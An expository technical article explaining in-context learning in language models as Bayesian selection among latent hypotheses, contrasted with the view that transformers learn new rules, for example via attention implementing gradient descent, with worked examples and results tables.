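# In-context learning as selection among hypotheses

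## What in-context learning is, and what it means to select a hypothesis

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a user writes a few English words with their French translations, then adds one more English word, and the model continues with its French translation. Since 2020, when the ability became widely known, researchers have disagreed about what the examples contribute. They may teach the model a rule it lacked, or they may only indicate which of the many tasks it learned in training it should perform.

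### From next-token prediction to in-context learning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position it gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, where the vertical bar reads "given":

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

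During pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that come next. Nobody labels the tasks in this text, but it contains glossaries, quizzes, sums and biographies, and the network can only reach a low error on them by reproducing their regularities.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a *prompt*, and the network produces a probable continuation. A *demonstration* is one worked input-output pair in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They gave it an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), a single demonstration ("one-shot"), or as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10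 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Demonstrations that answer other trivia questions are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, so the gain more likely came from showing the model what sort of answer to give. On other tasks, such as using an invented word after seeing its definition once, recall from training is a less obvious explanation. Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that their terms are neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognizes patterns from training.

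Some researchers use the term more broadly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any case in which earlier context improves later predictions, including instructions, role play and working out what a pronoun refers to. Most of the theory concerns demonstrations, but instructions are relevant too, since they also reduce the number of tasks that a prompt could be about.

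Demonstrations often leave the task open. Consider this prompt:

0 -> 0, 2 -> 4, 5 ->

Doubling and squaring both fit the pairs 2 -> 4 and 0 -> 0, but for the input 5 doubling gives 10 and squaring gives 25. The pair 2 -> 4 also fits "add two", which 0 -> 0 excludes, and a further pair 3 -> 6 would exclude squaring. The value of a demonstration therefore depends on which rules it tells apart. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this on language models by comparing demonstrations that fit several plausible rules with demonstrations that come closer to identifying one rule. It kept the template, the number of demonstrations and the test questions the same, so that only the informativeness of the demonstrations varied. The identifying demonstrations gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose.

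### Hypotheses, and what a prompt does to them

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps inputs to outputs and could have produced the demonstrations. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses that have some weight before the prompt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a space of 60 rules, each with a weight of 1/60. Each rule sorts messages by two of six properties, such as whether the message concerns travel, and requires each of the two to be present or absent. Six properties make 15 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations, which gives the 60 rules.

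For any given message, one combination in each pair matches, so 15 of the 60 rules put the message in group A. A demonstration that shows the message in group A eliminates the other 45. A written note that travel is one of the two properties leaves 20 of the 60. The note narrows the hypotheses but by itself changes no prediction, because 5 of the 20 remaining rules put any new message in group A, the same quarter as before.

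Bayes' rule states how the weights should move in general. Write h for a hypothesis:

P(h | prompt) = P(prompt | h) × P(h) / P(prompt)

Here P(h) is the *prior*, the weight on h before the prompt. The *likelihood*, P(prompt | h), is the probability that h would have produced this prompt. The *posterior*, P(h | prompt), is the weight afterwards. The denominator adds up likelihood times prior over every hypothesis, which makes the posteriors sum to one. To predict an output, one then averages over the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior. The result is the *posterior predictive*:

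P(output | prompt) = sum over all h of P(output | h, prompt) × P(h | prompt)

In the prompt with 0 -> 0 and 2 -> 4, doubling and squaring have the same likelihood, so only their priors can make one more probable than the other. If these were the only two candidates and doubling had three times the prior probability of squaring, the prediction for 5 would be 10 with probability 0.75 and 25 with probability 0.25.

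Likelihoods also come in degrees. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out a case with noise, where inputs are sixteen ordered positions, labels are 0 or 1, and each label has an 8% chance of being wrong. Fourteen of sixteen observations fit the rule "label 1 from position 4 upwards", but the other two show label 0 at position 15. If the rule is right, both of those labels are errors, and they multiply its likelihood by 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. For a rule that predicts label 0 at position 15, the same two observations contribute a factor of 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Under such a rule, label 1 might stop at position 14, or position 15 might be a lone exception. The exact posterior gives 0.71 to rules with an upper end and 0.21 to rules with an exception. This uncertainty doesn't affect the prediction for a new input at position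 2, where every candidate predicts the same label, but at position 16 the two explanations predict opposite labels.

The hypotheses in such a calculation are *latent*, or hidden, because the text does not state which one produced it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate this with biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish" as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". They treat the pattern of a biography as the latent variable and the examples as evidence for it.

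In probability theory, the *sample space* is the set of all possible outcomes. Here, an outcome is a pairing of a hypothesis with a text that the hypothesis could produce. Conditioning on a prompt removes every pairing whose text does not begin with that prompt, and the posterior of a hypothesis is its share of the remaining probability. A hypothesis that could never have produced the prompt loses all its pairings, while one that would seldom have produced it keeps little of its original probability. A prompt therefore does cut down the sample space, but most papers instead name the thing being selected. The usual term is "hypothesis space", as in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023). Xie and colleagues use "latent concept", and *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses "task set".

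"Selection" is a slightly misleading word, since Bayes' rule has no step that chooses a hypothesis. Xie and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and count a concept as selected when it has nearly all the posterior probability, which under their conditions happens exponentially fast as examples accumulate. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* also considers a stricter sense, in which the predictor uses only the most probable hypothesis. Averaging over hypotheses changes the prediction gradually, whereas using only the most probable one makes the prediction jump when a different hypothesis becomes the most probable.

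The Bayesian account does not require the network to store a list of rules. If the pretraining text came from a mixture of latent tasks, and the network predicted that text perfectly, its next-token probabilities would equal the posterior predictive, however it computed them. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, so experiments are needed to determine how closely they follow Bayes' rule.

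### A worked example: rotation or arbitrary bijection

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) gives an example, simple enough to compute by hand, for comparing small transformers (the network design behind most language models) with the exact answer. The example uses sixteen symbols, numbered 0 to 15. A *rotation* adds the same number to every input and wraps round after 15, so there are 16 rotations. A *bijection* is any function that gives each input a different output, so there are 16! bijections (16 × 15 × … × 1, or about 21 trillion). A fair coin chooses one of these two classes, and a uniform draw then chooses a function from it. The learner sees input-output pairs from that function, never the same input twice.

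Say the first pair is 3 -> 8. Only one of the sixteen rotations fits, "add 5", so the pair has probability 1/16 under the rotation class. Under the bijection class, 3 is equally likely to map to any of the sixteen outputs, so the pair's probability is also 1/16. Because the two are equal, the probability of "rotation" stays at 0.5.

The second pair is 10 -> 15, which also fits "add 5". Under the rotation class, this pair has probability 1 given the first, which already fixed the rotation, so the two pairs together have probability 1/16. Under the bijection class, 10 could have gone to any of the 15 unused outputs, so the two pairs together have probability 1/16 × 1/15, or 1/240. The data are now 15 times as probable under rotation. With equal prior odds, the posterior probability of the rotation class is 15/(15 + 1), or 0.938. A third pair, 14 -> 3 (14 plus 5 is 19, which wraps round to 3),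 multiplies the ratio by 14 to give 210, and the posterior rises to 210/211, or 0.995.

For k pairs that all fit one rotation, the formulas are:

P(pairs | rotation) = 1/16

P(pairs | bijection) = (16 − k)! / 16!

P(rotation | pairs) = P(pairs | rotation) / [P(pairs | rotation) + P(pairs | bijection)]

The equal priors of one half cancel out of the last line. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*.

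The prediction for a new input combines the predictions of the two classes. If the function is a rotation, the pairs determine the output. If it came from the bijection class, each of the 16 − k unused outputs is equally likely. The output that the rotation predicts has probability P(rotation | pairs) + P(bijection | pairs)/(16 − k), every other unused output has probability P(bijection | pairs)/(16 − k), and outputs already used have probability zero. For input 6 after the three pairs above, a Bayesian predictor assigns probability 0.996 to output 11 and about 0.0004 to each of the twelve other unused outputs.

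| Pairs seen | Bayes factor for rotation | Probability of the rotation class | Probability of the output that the rotation predicts | Probability of each other unused output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.00003 |

After three pairs, only one rotation still fits, compared with 13! bijections, which is more than six billion. The rotation is still more probable because Bayes' rule compares the total probability of the functions that fit, not how many functions fit. The two classes started with equal probability, so each rotation had a prior of 1/32, while the bijection class's half was spread over 21 trillion functions. Simpler classes therefore gain an advantage without any separate preference for simplicity. Statisticians call this the Occam factor.

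The result also depends on the prior odds. If the probability of rotations had started at 1% instead of 50%, the same three pairs would have raised it only to 68%. No number of pairs would have raised it from zero. A single pair that breaks the pattern, such as 6 -> 2, reduces the probability of rotations to zero, and the prediction becomes uniform over the unused outputs.

### Three positions, and why they are hard to tell apart

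Li, Hou and colleagues sort theories of in-context learning into three groups, which cover the field if they are broadened slightly. On the selection view, the model learned a set of tasks in pretraining, and the demonstrations only determine which one it performs. On the learning view, pretraining gives the model a general procedure for fitting rules to data, and applying it to the demonstrations can produce a rule the model didn't already have. On the combination view, the model chains or adjusts tasks it learned in pretraining, which can produce a new task.

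These look alike from the outside, because example pairs go in and a prediction comes out, as with any learning algorithm. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that by this description even ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula to data, is an in-context learner.

The views also overlap mathematically. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with two ideal predictors that both apply Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. The *memorizing predictor*'s prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the *generalizing predictor*'s prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came.

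Suppose, for example, that a model was trained on draws from two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and that ten draws from a new urn give seven reds. The memorizing predictor puts 0.996 of its weight on the 80% urn and predicts red with probability 0.80. The generalizing predictor, with a uniform prior over all proportions, predicts red with probability (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. If 70% of later draws are also red, its prediction will settle at 0.70, while the memorizing predictor's will stay at 0.80, so an experimenter can easily tell the two apart. But if training had included a thousand urns spread evenly over all proportions, some would be very close to 70% red, and the two predictors would give almost the same answers.

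When the hypothesis space is infinite, the two descriptions can be equivalent. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) works this out for noisy linear regression, where each task is a set of coefficients. Applying Bayes' rule with a Gaussian prior over all possible coefficients gives ridge regression, a standard algorithm for learning coefficients from data. This can be described as selecting from infinitely many linear rules or as learning a new one, and the predictions are identical.

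Combining stored tasks similarly enlarges the set of hypotheses. A hundred tasks, chained in sequences of up to three, make more than a million composite tasks. If all of these count as hypotheses the model had before the prompt, success on an unfamiliar task is not evidence against selection. And if the hypothesis space contains every possible rule, "the model selected a hypothesis" is true of any result. The claim is informative only if we specify which hypotheses have weight before the prompt, and how much. Nobody can do this for a large language model, which is why much of the evidence comes from small networks whose training tasks the experimenters chose.

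## The view that a prompt picks out a task the model already holds

A model predicts text better if it adapts to the kind of document it is continuing, such as a recipe, a product review or a list of questions with answers, so pretraining favors this adaptation. According to the selection view, a prompt full of demonstrations triggers the same adaptation. If so, in-context learning needs no separate mechanism, which would explain why it appeared in models that developers had trained only to predict text. Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model simple enough that they could prove when in-context learning works.

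### Documents with a hidden concept

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. In a *hidden Markov model*, each state produces a token, and a reader sees the tokens but not the states. In a biography, for instance, the hidden states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist". A table of transition probabilities gives how often each state follows another.

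Xie and colleagues define a concept as one such table. To generate each document in their imaginary pretraining corpus, they draw a concept at random from the prior and run the hidden Markov model with that concept's table. The corpus is a mixture of hidden Markov models, one per concept. Since the concept stays the same throughout a document, the early tokens carry information about it that helps predict the later ones.

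In a prompt, by contrast, a single concept, the *prompt concept*, generates several short examples of equal length. The last token of each example is its output, and the tokens before it are its input. Each example starts independently of the previous one, and a delimiter such as a line break separates them. The prompt ends with a new input that has no output.

Such a prompt is very unlikely to appear in the corpus. After "German", a biography would normally go on to an occupation, but the prompt jumps straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". This is a problem for the theory because the standard theorem on how posteriors concentrate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem) typically assumes independent observations from the distribution that the model describes. Xie and colleagues had to show that a predictor fitted to ordinary documents would still settle on the right concept when given text that such documents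 almost never contain.

### How the evidence builds up

Without the awkward jumps, the core of the argument takes a few lines. Dividing Bayes' rule for task A by Bayes' rule for task B cancels the probability of the prompt. If the examples are independent given the task, taking logarithms leaves a sum:

log [P(A | prompt) / P(B | prompt)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + sum over i of log [P(exampleᵢ | A) / P(exampleᵢ | B)]

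The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, and each example then adds its own log-likelihood ratio. If task A really did produce the examples, the average size of one such addition is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of B from A:

KL(A ‖ B) = sum over x of P(x | A) × log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

KL(A ‖ B) is zero if the two tasks give every possible example the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. After n examples the sum is close to n × KL(A ‖ B), so the odds in favor of A are roughly the prior odds multiplied by e^(n × KL(A ‖ B)). The prior odds stay fixed as n grows, so enough examples will overcome any prior disadvantage unless the prior of A is zero.

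Suppose a corpus contains encyclopedia entries and staff directories, and the directories are a thousand times as common. In the encyclopedia, a nationality follows a name 90% of the time and an occupation 10%. In the directories, the figures are 30% and 70%. A prompt lists names, each with a nationality or an occupation, in the encyclopedia's proportions. Each nationality triples the odds for "encyclopedia" (0.9/0.3), while each occupation divides them by seven (0.7/0.1). The KL divergence is 0.9 × log 3 − 0.1 × log 7, or 0.79 nats, so a typical example multiplies the odds by e^0.79, about 2.2.

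At that rate, nine examples make up for the thousandfold disadvantage. Before any examples, an ideal Bayesian predictor assigns a probability of 0.30 to a nationality following a new name. The probability rises to 0.74 after ten examples, nine of which give a nationality, and to 0.90 after twenty, eighteen of which do.

### When the jumps between examples count against the right task

The jumps can change this result. A directory may well go from one person to the next after a single fact, which an encyclopedia seldom does. Each jump in the prompt is then evidence for "directory", although it gives no information about the task the user has in mind. The table gives the odds for "encyclopedia" when jumps are equally common in both kinds of document, twice as common in directories, and three times as common in directories.

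| Examples | Jumps equally common | Twice as common in directories | Three times as common in directories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 1 | 1 to 364 | 1 to 21,000 |
| 20 | 7,900 to 1 | 1 to 133 | 1 to 441,000 |
| 40 | 63 billion to 1 | 1 to 18 | 1 to 194 million |
| 100 | about 10³¹ to 1 | 24 to 1 | 1 to about 10¹⁶ |

In the middle case, the evidence within each example (0.79 nats) exceeds the misleading evidence from each jump (log 2, or 0.69 nats), so the right task wins, but only after about 69 examples. In the last case, each jump contributes log 3, or 1.10 nats, of misleading evidence, so every further example makes the right task less likely.

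The *distinguishability condition* of Xie and colleagues is a general version of this comparison. For every concept θ other than the prompt concept θ*, it requires

KL₂(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KLₖ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in an example, and KLⱼ is the divergence between the two concepts' predictions for the j-th token, given the tokens before it. The right side bounds the misleading evidence. ε_start covers the unusual way examples begin, and ε_delim the delimiters. If the condition holds, then as the number of examples grows, the most probable output given the prompt converges to the most probable output under the prompt concept. The error rate then reaches the lowest value that any predictor could achieve.

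The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because the right side assumes the worst case at every jump. For example, the term ε_start is the logarithm of one over the smallest probability of any hidden state at the start of a document. With 100 hidden states, that probability is at most 1/100, so the theorem applies only if each example provides more than 4.6 nats of evidence.

Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, since each additional token adds a term on the left and leaves the right side unchanged. The inputs are therefore informative, as is their pairing with outputs. A concept that fails the condition must make predictions fairly similar to those of the prompt concept, so confusing the two adds limited error. Under some further assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that this extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

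They tested how the length of demonstrations affects GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. The test passages had 200 to 300 characters. Five demonstrations of that length gave 69.8% accuracy, and five longer ones (500 to 600 characters) gave 70.7%, even though they resembled the test passages less. Repeating the five short ones gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The theory predicts this ranking, but the differences are small and come from one dataset.

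### The GINC experiments

In their main experiments, from 2021, Xie and colleagues used an artificial corpus they called GINC. Each hidden state combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as a nationality, and a fixed grid of ten entities by ten properties maps each pair to a token. At each step, the entity stays the same with a probability of at least 0.9, while the property changes according to the concept's table. The corpus had five concepts with equal priors and 1,000 documents containing about ten million tokens.

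On this corpus they trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The test prompts had between 0 and 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens, it was as follows:

| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
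|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because different hidden states less often share a token, so the tokens reveal more about the states.

Three variations, all with the 4-layer transformer and the smallest vocabulary, tested whether the mixture of concepts was responsible for in-context learning. When the corpus contained only one concept, more examples brought no improvement. A corpus of random transitions, in which every possible pair of neighboring tokens occurred, did not produce in-context learning either. In the last variation, the network was trained on the normal corpus and prompted with five new concepts, and it failed on those too. A network that had learned a general method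 for estimating transition tables should have handled new ones, so this result favors selection. The test is narrow, however, because five concepts are very few and this was the weakest network in the table.

Models trained on GINC also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. In a version of GINC with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. They suggest that the unfamiliar format of a prompt is distracting at first. In terms of the table of odds above, the misleading evidence from the jumps would initially outweigh the evidence from the examples.

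### How many examples are enough

Xie and colleagues proved their theorem for the limit of infinitely many examples, but users typically supply a handful. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a guarantee for a finite number of examples. It also drops the hidden Markov models and allows almost any mixture of tasks, provided that the text before a delimiter is nearly independent of the text after it, every token always has a probability of at least c₂, and every task has a prior of at least c₃.

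In the simplest case, where the delimiter makes the examples exactly independent, the likelihood of a wrong task falls below a fraction ε of the right task's likelihood, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds both of these quantities:

16 T² × log(1/δ) × log²(1/c₂) / KL²

2 log(1/ε) / (KL − 8 log(1/c₂))

T is the length of an example in tokens, and KL is the smallest divergence between the right task and any other. Suppose an example has 20 tokens, c₂ is 0.01, the divergence is 50 nats per example, and ε and δ are 0.01 and 0.05. The first quantity is then 163, and the second is below one. The figure of 163 is very cautious, since a Bayesian predictor with 50 nats of evidence per example would normally identify the task from a single example. The second formula is meaningful only if the divergence exceeds 8 log(1/c₂), here 37 nats, which only very dissimilar tasks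 would reach.

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision and, in the theorem about predictions, with the logarithm of 1/c₃, so even a rare task needs relatively few additional examples. The guarantee still holds when labels in the prompt are randomly changed, a result Wies and colleagues connect with experiments on real models.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, obtained a bound that doesn't require the tasks to be distinguishable. A Bayesian predictor's probability for a series of outputs is a weighted average over tasks, so it is at least the right task's prior times the probability that this task gives the outputs. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the task from the start by at most log(1/prior), however long the prompt is. For one of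 a million equally probable tasks, this is 13.8 nats, or an average of 0.14 nats per example over a hundred examples. The predictor may never become certain of the task, but where it is still unsure, the remaining candidates must make similar predictions.

### How a transformer could average over tasks

Statisticians call the weighted averaging in such a predictor *Bayesian model averaging*. Any network that perfectly fits the pretraining text reproduces this averaging, which is consistent with the LSTM's success on GINC. Zhang and colleagues also ask how a transformer specifically could compute the average.

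A transformer's characteristic component is *attention*, which compares a "query" vector at each position with a "key" vector for every available position. It outputs a weighted sum of "value" vectors, giving more weight to those whose keys resemble the query. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the inputs of the demonstrations supply the keys, their outputs supply the values, and the new input supplies the query. They model the hidden task as a linear map from features of the keys to the values, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise.

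The Bayesian average over all such maps is then exactly a weighted sum of the values. The weights depend on how similar the query is to each key, corrected for how similar the keys are to one another. Standard attention lacks this correction, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree up to a constant factor in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, under particular assumptions about the vectors. Attention can therefore approximate model averaging, but the proof does not show that trained language models use it this way. As with ridge regression, the calculation can equally be described as selecting a linear map or as learning one.

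Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these two aspects. In their setting, pretraining mixes a finite number of task families, such as linear functions and a family of curved functions, and each prompt uses one function from one family. They begin with an identity for the average squared error:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty that the prompt leaves even for the ideal predictor. For example, if the right value is 4 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4, the ideal prediction is 5 and the variance is 3. A network that predicts 5.5 has an expected squared error of 3.25, of which 0.25 is its Bayes gap. More pretraining can reduce the gap but not the variance, which only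 more examples in the prompt can reduce.

With k examples and F families, the part of the variance that comes from not knowing the family is at most proportional to

[(1 − α)/α] × e^(−Dk/2) + (F − 1) × e^(−Ck)

where α is the prior of the right family, and C and D are positive constants that depend on how easily the data tell the families apart. This is again the exponential decline derived above, and the number of examples needed to keep it small grows only with the logarithm of F. The error that remains is bounded by the *minimax risk* of the right family, which is the lowest worst-case error that any method could guarantee for functions of that family. It declines more slowly as the examples determine the particular function. Tests with few examples therefore mainly measure whether a model can recognize a type of task, and tests with many also measure how well it can fit a function within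 that type. The selection view describes the first of these better than the second.

Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a GPT-2-type transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. Its error closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor, and after about three examples came close to the error of a predictor that knew the function family in advance. The word "provably" in the title needs qualification because, although the identity holds for any predictor, the proof that pretraining makes the Bayes gap small covers only a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal weight. The evidence for standard attention is experimental.

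### What the results depend on

All of these proofs assume that pretraining text comes from a mixture of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) notes that most theoretical studies of in-context learning assume finite mixtures, so their results agree partly because they share a starting point. A Stanford AI Lab post defends the assumption for real text because the sentences or table rows in a document tend to share a topic and a format. An FAQ page, for instance, alternates between questions and answers. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that models trained on such sources necessarily adapt to context, because no single sequence displays everything the source can produce.

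If documents had no lasting hidden property, earlier examples would not help predict later ones, and in-context learning should disappear, as it did in the one-concept version of GINC. Real text probably has such properties, but it is less clear that they form a finite list of well-separated tasks. Wies and colleagues assume that every task has a prior of at least c₃, so there are at most 1/c₃ tasks, and Wakayama and Suzuki also assume a finite number of families. With infinitely many tasks, some can be arbitrarily similar to the right one, and then no single exponential rate applies to all of them. The weaker result of Xie and colleagues, that confusing similar concepts reduces accuracy only slightly, still holds.

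The post also cites a study of real pretraining data, in which Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J, an open language model, was much better at arithmetic with numbers that appear often in that data. The post presents this as support for the selection view, on the grounds that familiar inputs make it easier to locate the right task. However, the model could also produce this correlation by simply recalling common sums.

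The proofs also require the network to match the pretraining distribution. Xie and colleagues assume an exact match. Wies and colleagues allow a small error, but it must be small after every possible sequence of tokens, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Training keeps the error small only on average over the text in the corpus, and prompts made of unrelated examples are rare in any corpus. In the GINC experiments with the smallest vocabulary, the 16-layer transformer had a slightly lower loss on held-out documents than the LSTM (1.33 against 1.35) but was 11 percentage points less accurate on prompts. A low pretraining loss is therefore weak evidence that a network follows the ideal predictor on prompts, and direct tests of Bayesian consistency are necessary.

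Zhang and colleagues replace the exact match with an average one, but they assume that no prompt is more than κ times as probable in use as in the pretraining text. Their bound multiplies the pretraining error by κ, so if some prompts are a million times as probable in use, that error is multiplied by at least a million. The bound gives no guarantee for prompts that pretraining could never have produced. Their example is a model that has to calculate 2 × 3 after training on data with no numbers or mathematical symbols. The same limit would apply to instructions that pretraining could never have produced.

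Finally, the right task must have a prior above zero. If its prior is zero, the theorem of Xie and colleagues no longer applies, and both the bound of Zhang and colleagues and the factor (1 − α)/α in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound become infinite. Suppose the examples come from a task U that isn't among the stored tasks. Each example then adds KL(U ‖ B) − KL(U ‖ A) on average to the log odds of stored task A over stored task B, so a Bayesian predictor's weight moves exponentially fast to whichever stored task is closest to U. The predictor can become almost certain of the wrong task, and further examples will not correct it.

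Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in their setting is more about identifying a task than about learning it. This conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that every task in that setting belongs to the pretraining mixture. They leave open whether the result extends to tasks outside the mixture.

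## The view that the model learns a new rule from the examples

A network trained on a handful of tasks can predict well by storing each one. If almost every document involves a different task, storage no longer helps, and the network does better with a general method for working out a rule from examples. On the learning view, pretraining installs such a method. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Training slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks, and the network then uses its activations to fit a rule quickly to the demonstrations.

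### Transformers trained only on regression problems

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, asked whether models can learn new tasks from examples or only look up tasks learned in training. They trained transformers from scratch on artificial prompts. Each prompt listed pairs of an input x, consisting of 20 random numbers, and an output f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. They drew new coefficients from a normal distribution for every prompt. The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and was trained to predict each output from the pairs before it. Training covered 32 million functions, over 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each.

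With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, least squares finds the exact function after 20 examples. On functions that were not in its training data, the transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. Another network, trained on only 10,000 functions, did about as well as the first, although the best match among its training functions would give an error of about 0.5. Neither network can have been selecting from the functions it was trained on.

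They also trained separate transformers on other kinds of function, again with 20 inputs:

| Kind of function | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, only 3 coefficients not zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favors zero coefficients) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which combines many trees) |
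| Two-layer neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same design, trained on the examples) |

The transformer's large advantage on decision trees probably comes partly from its training on trees in which every branch depended only on whether some input was positive. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost just the signs of the inputs, its error fell from 0.62 to 0.31. A learning procedure that favors a certain kind of tree resembles a Bayesian predictor with a prior over trees, so this result fits either view.

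### How attention can perform gradient descent

If a transformer runs a learning procedure, its layers must be able to carry one out. The best-known proposal is gradient descent, the method by which developers train neural networks in the first place. It repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For a rule y = wx with a single coefficient, N examples and a step size η, one step is:

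new w = w + (η/N) × sum over i of (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

Starting from w = 0, one step gives this prediction for a new input x:

prediction = (η/N) × sum over i of yᵢ × (xᵢ x)

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer can compute exactly this sum. As in the analysis of model averaging above, the keys are the demonstrations' inputs, the values are their outputs, and the query is the new input. In a standard transformer, the softmax operation turns the similarities between the query and the keys into positive weights that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left out softmax, which gives *linear attention*.

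More layers can perform more steps. Each layer can subtract from every example's output the part that the current rule explains and leave the remainder for the next layer to fit, so the network doesn't need to store a changing w. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), with η = 0.2, the first layer gives a slope of 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 2), or 0.8, which leaves remainders of 1.2 and 1.4. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2), or 0.4. The slopes after each of the first four layers are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and they approach the least-squares value of 1.6.

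In parallel work, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructed a different transformer that performs a step of gradient descent. It also constructed one that computes ridge regression by taking in one example at a time. For d inputs, the size of the internal vectors grows with d² in the ridge regression transformer, compared with d in the gradient descent one.

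### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. There is good evidence that training does find them for one layer of linear attention. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random regression problems, its weights matched their construction after a correction for scale. Averaging the trained and constructed weights produced a layer with the same error as either.

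*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* goes further and proves where training ends up, given suitable starting weights and unlimited training prompts. With a single input variable, the trained layer predicts

prediction = x × (average of yᵢ xᵢ in the prompt) / [v × (1 + 2/N)]

where v is the variance of the inputs in training and N is the number of examples in each training prompt. The proof allows the prompt to contain any linear rule, including one with noisy outputs. If the true rule is curved, the layer approximates the best straight line.

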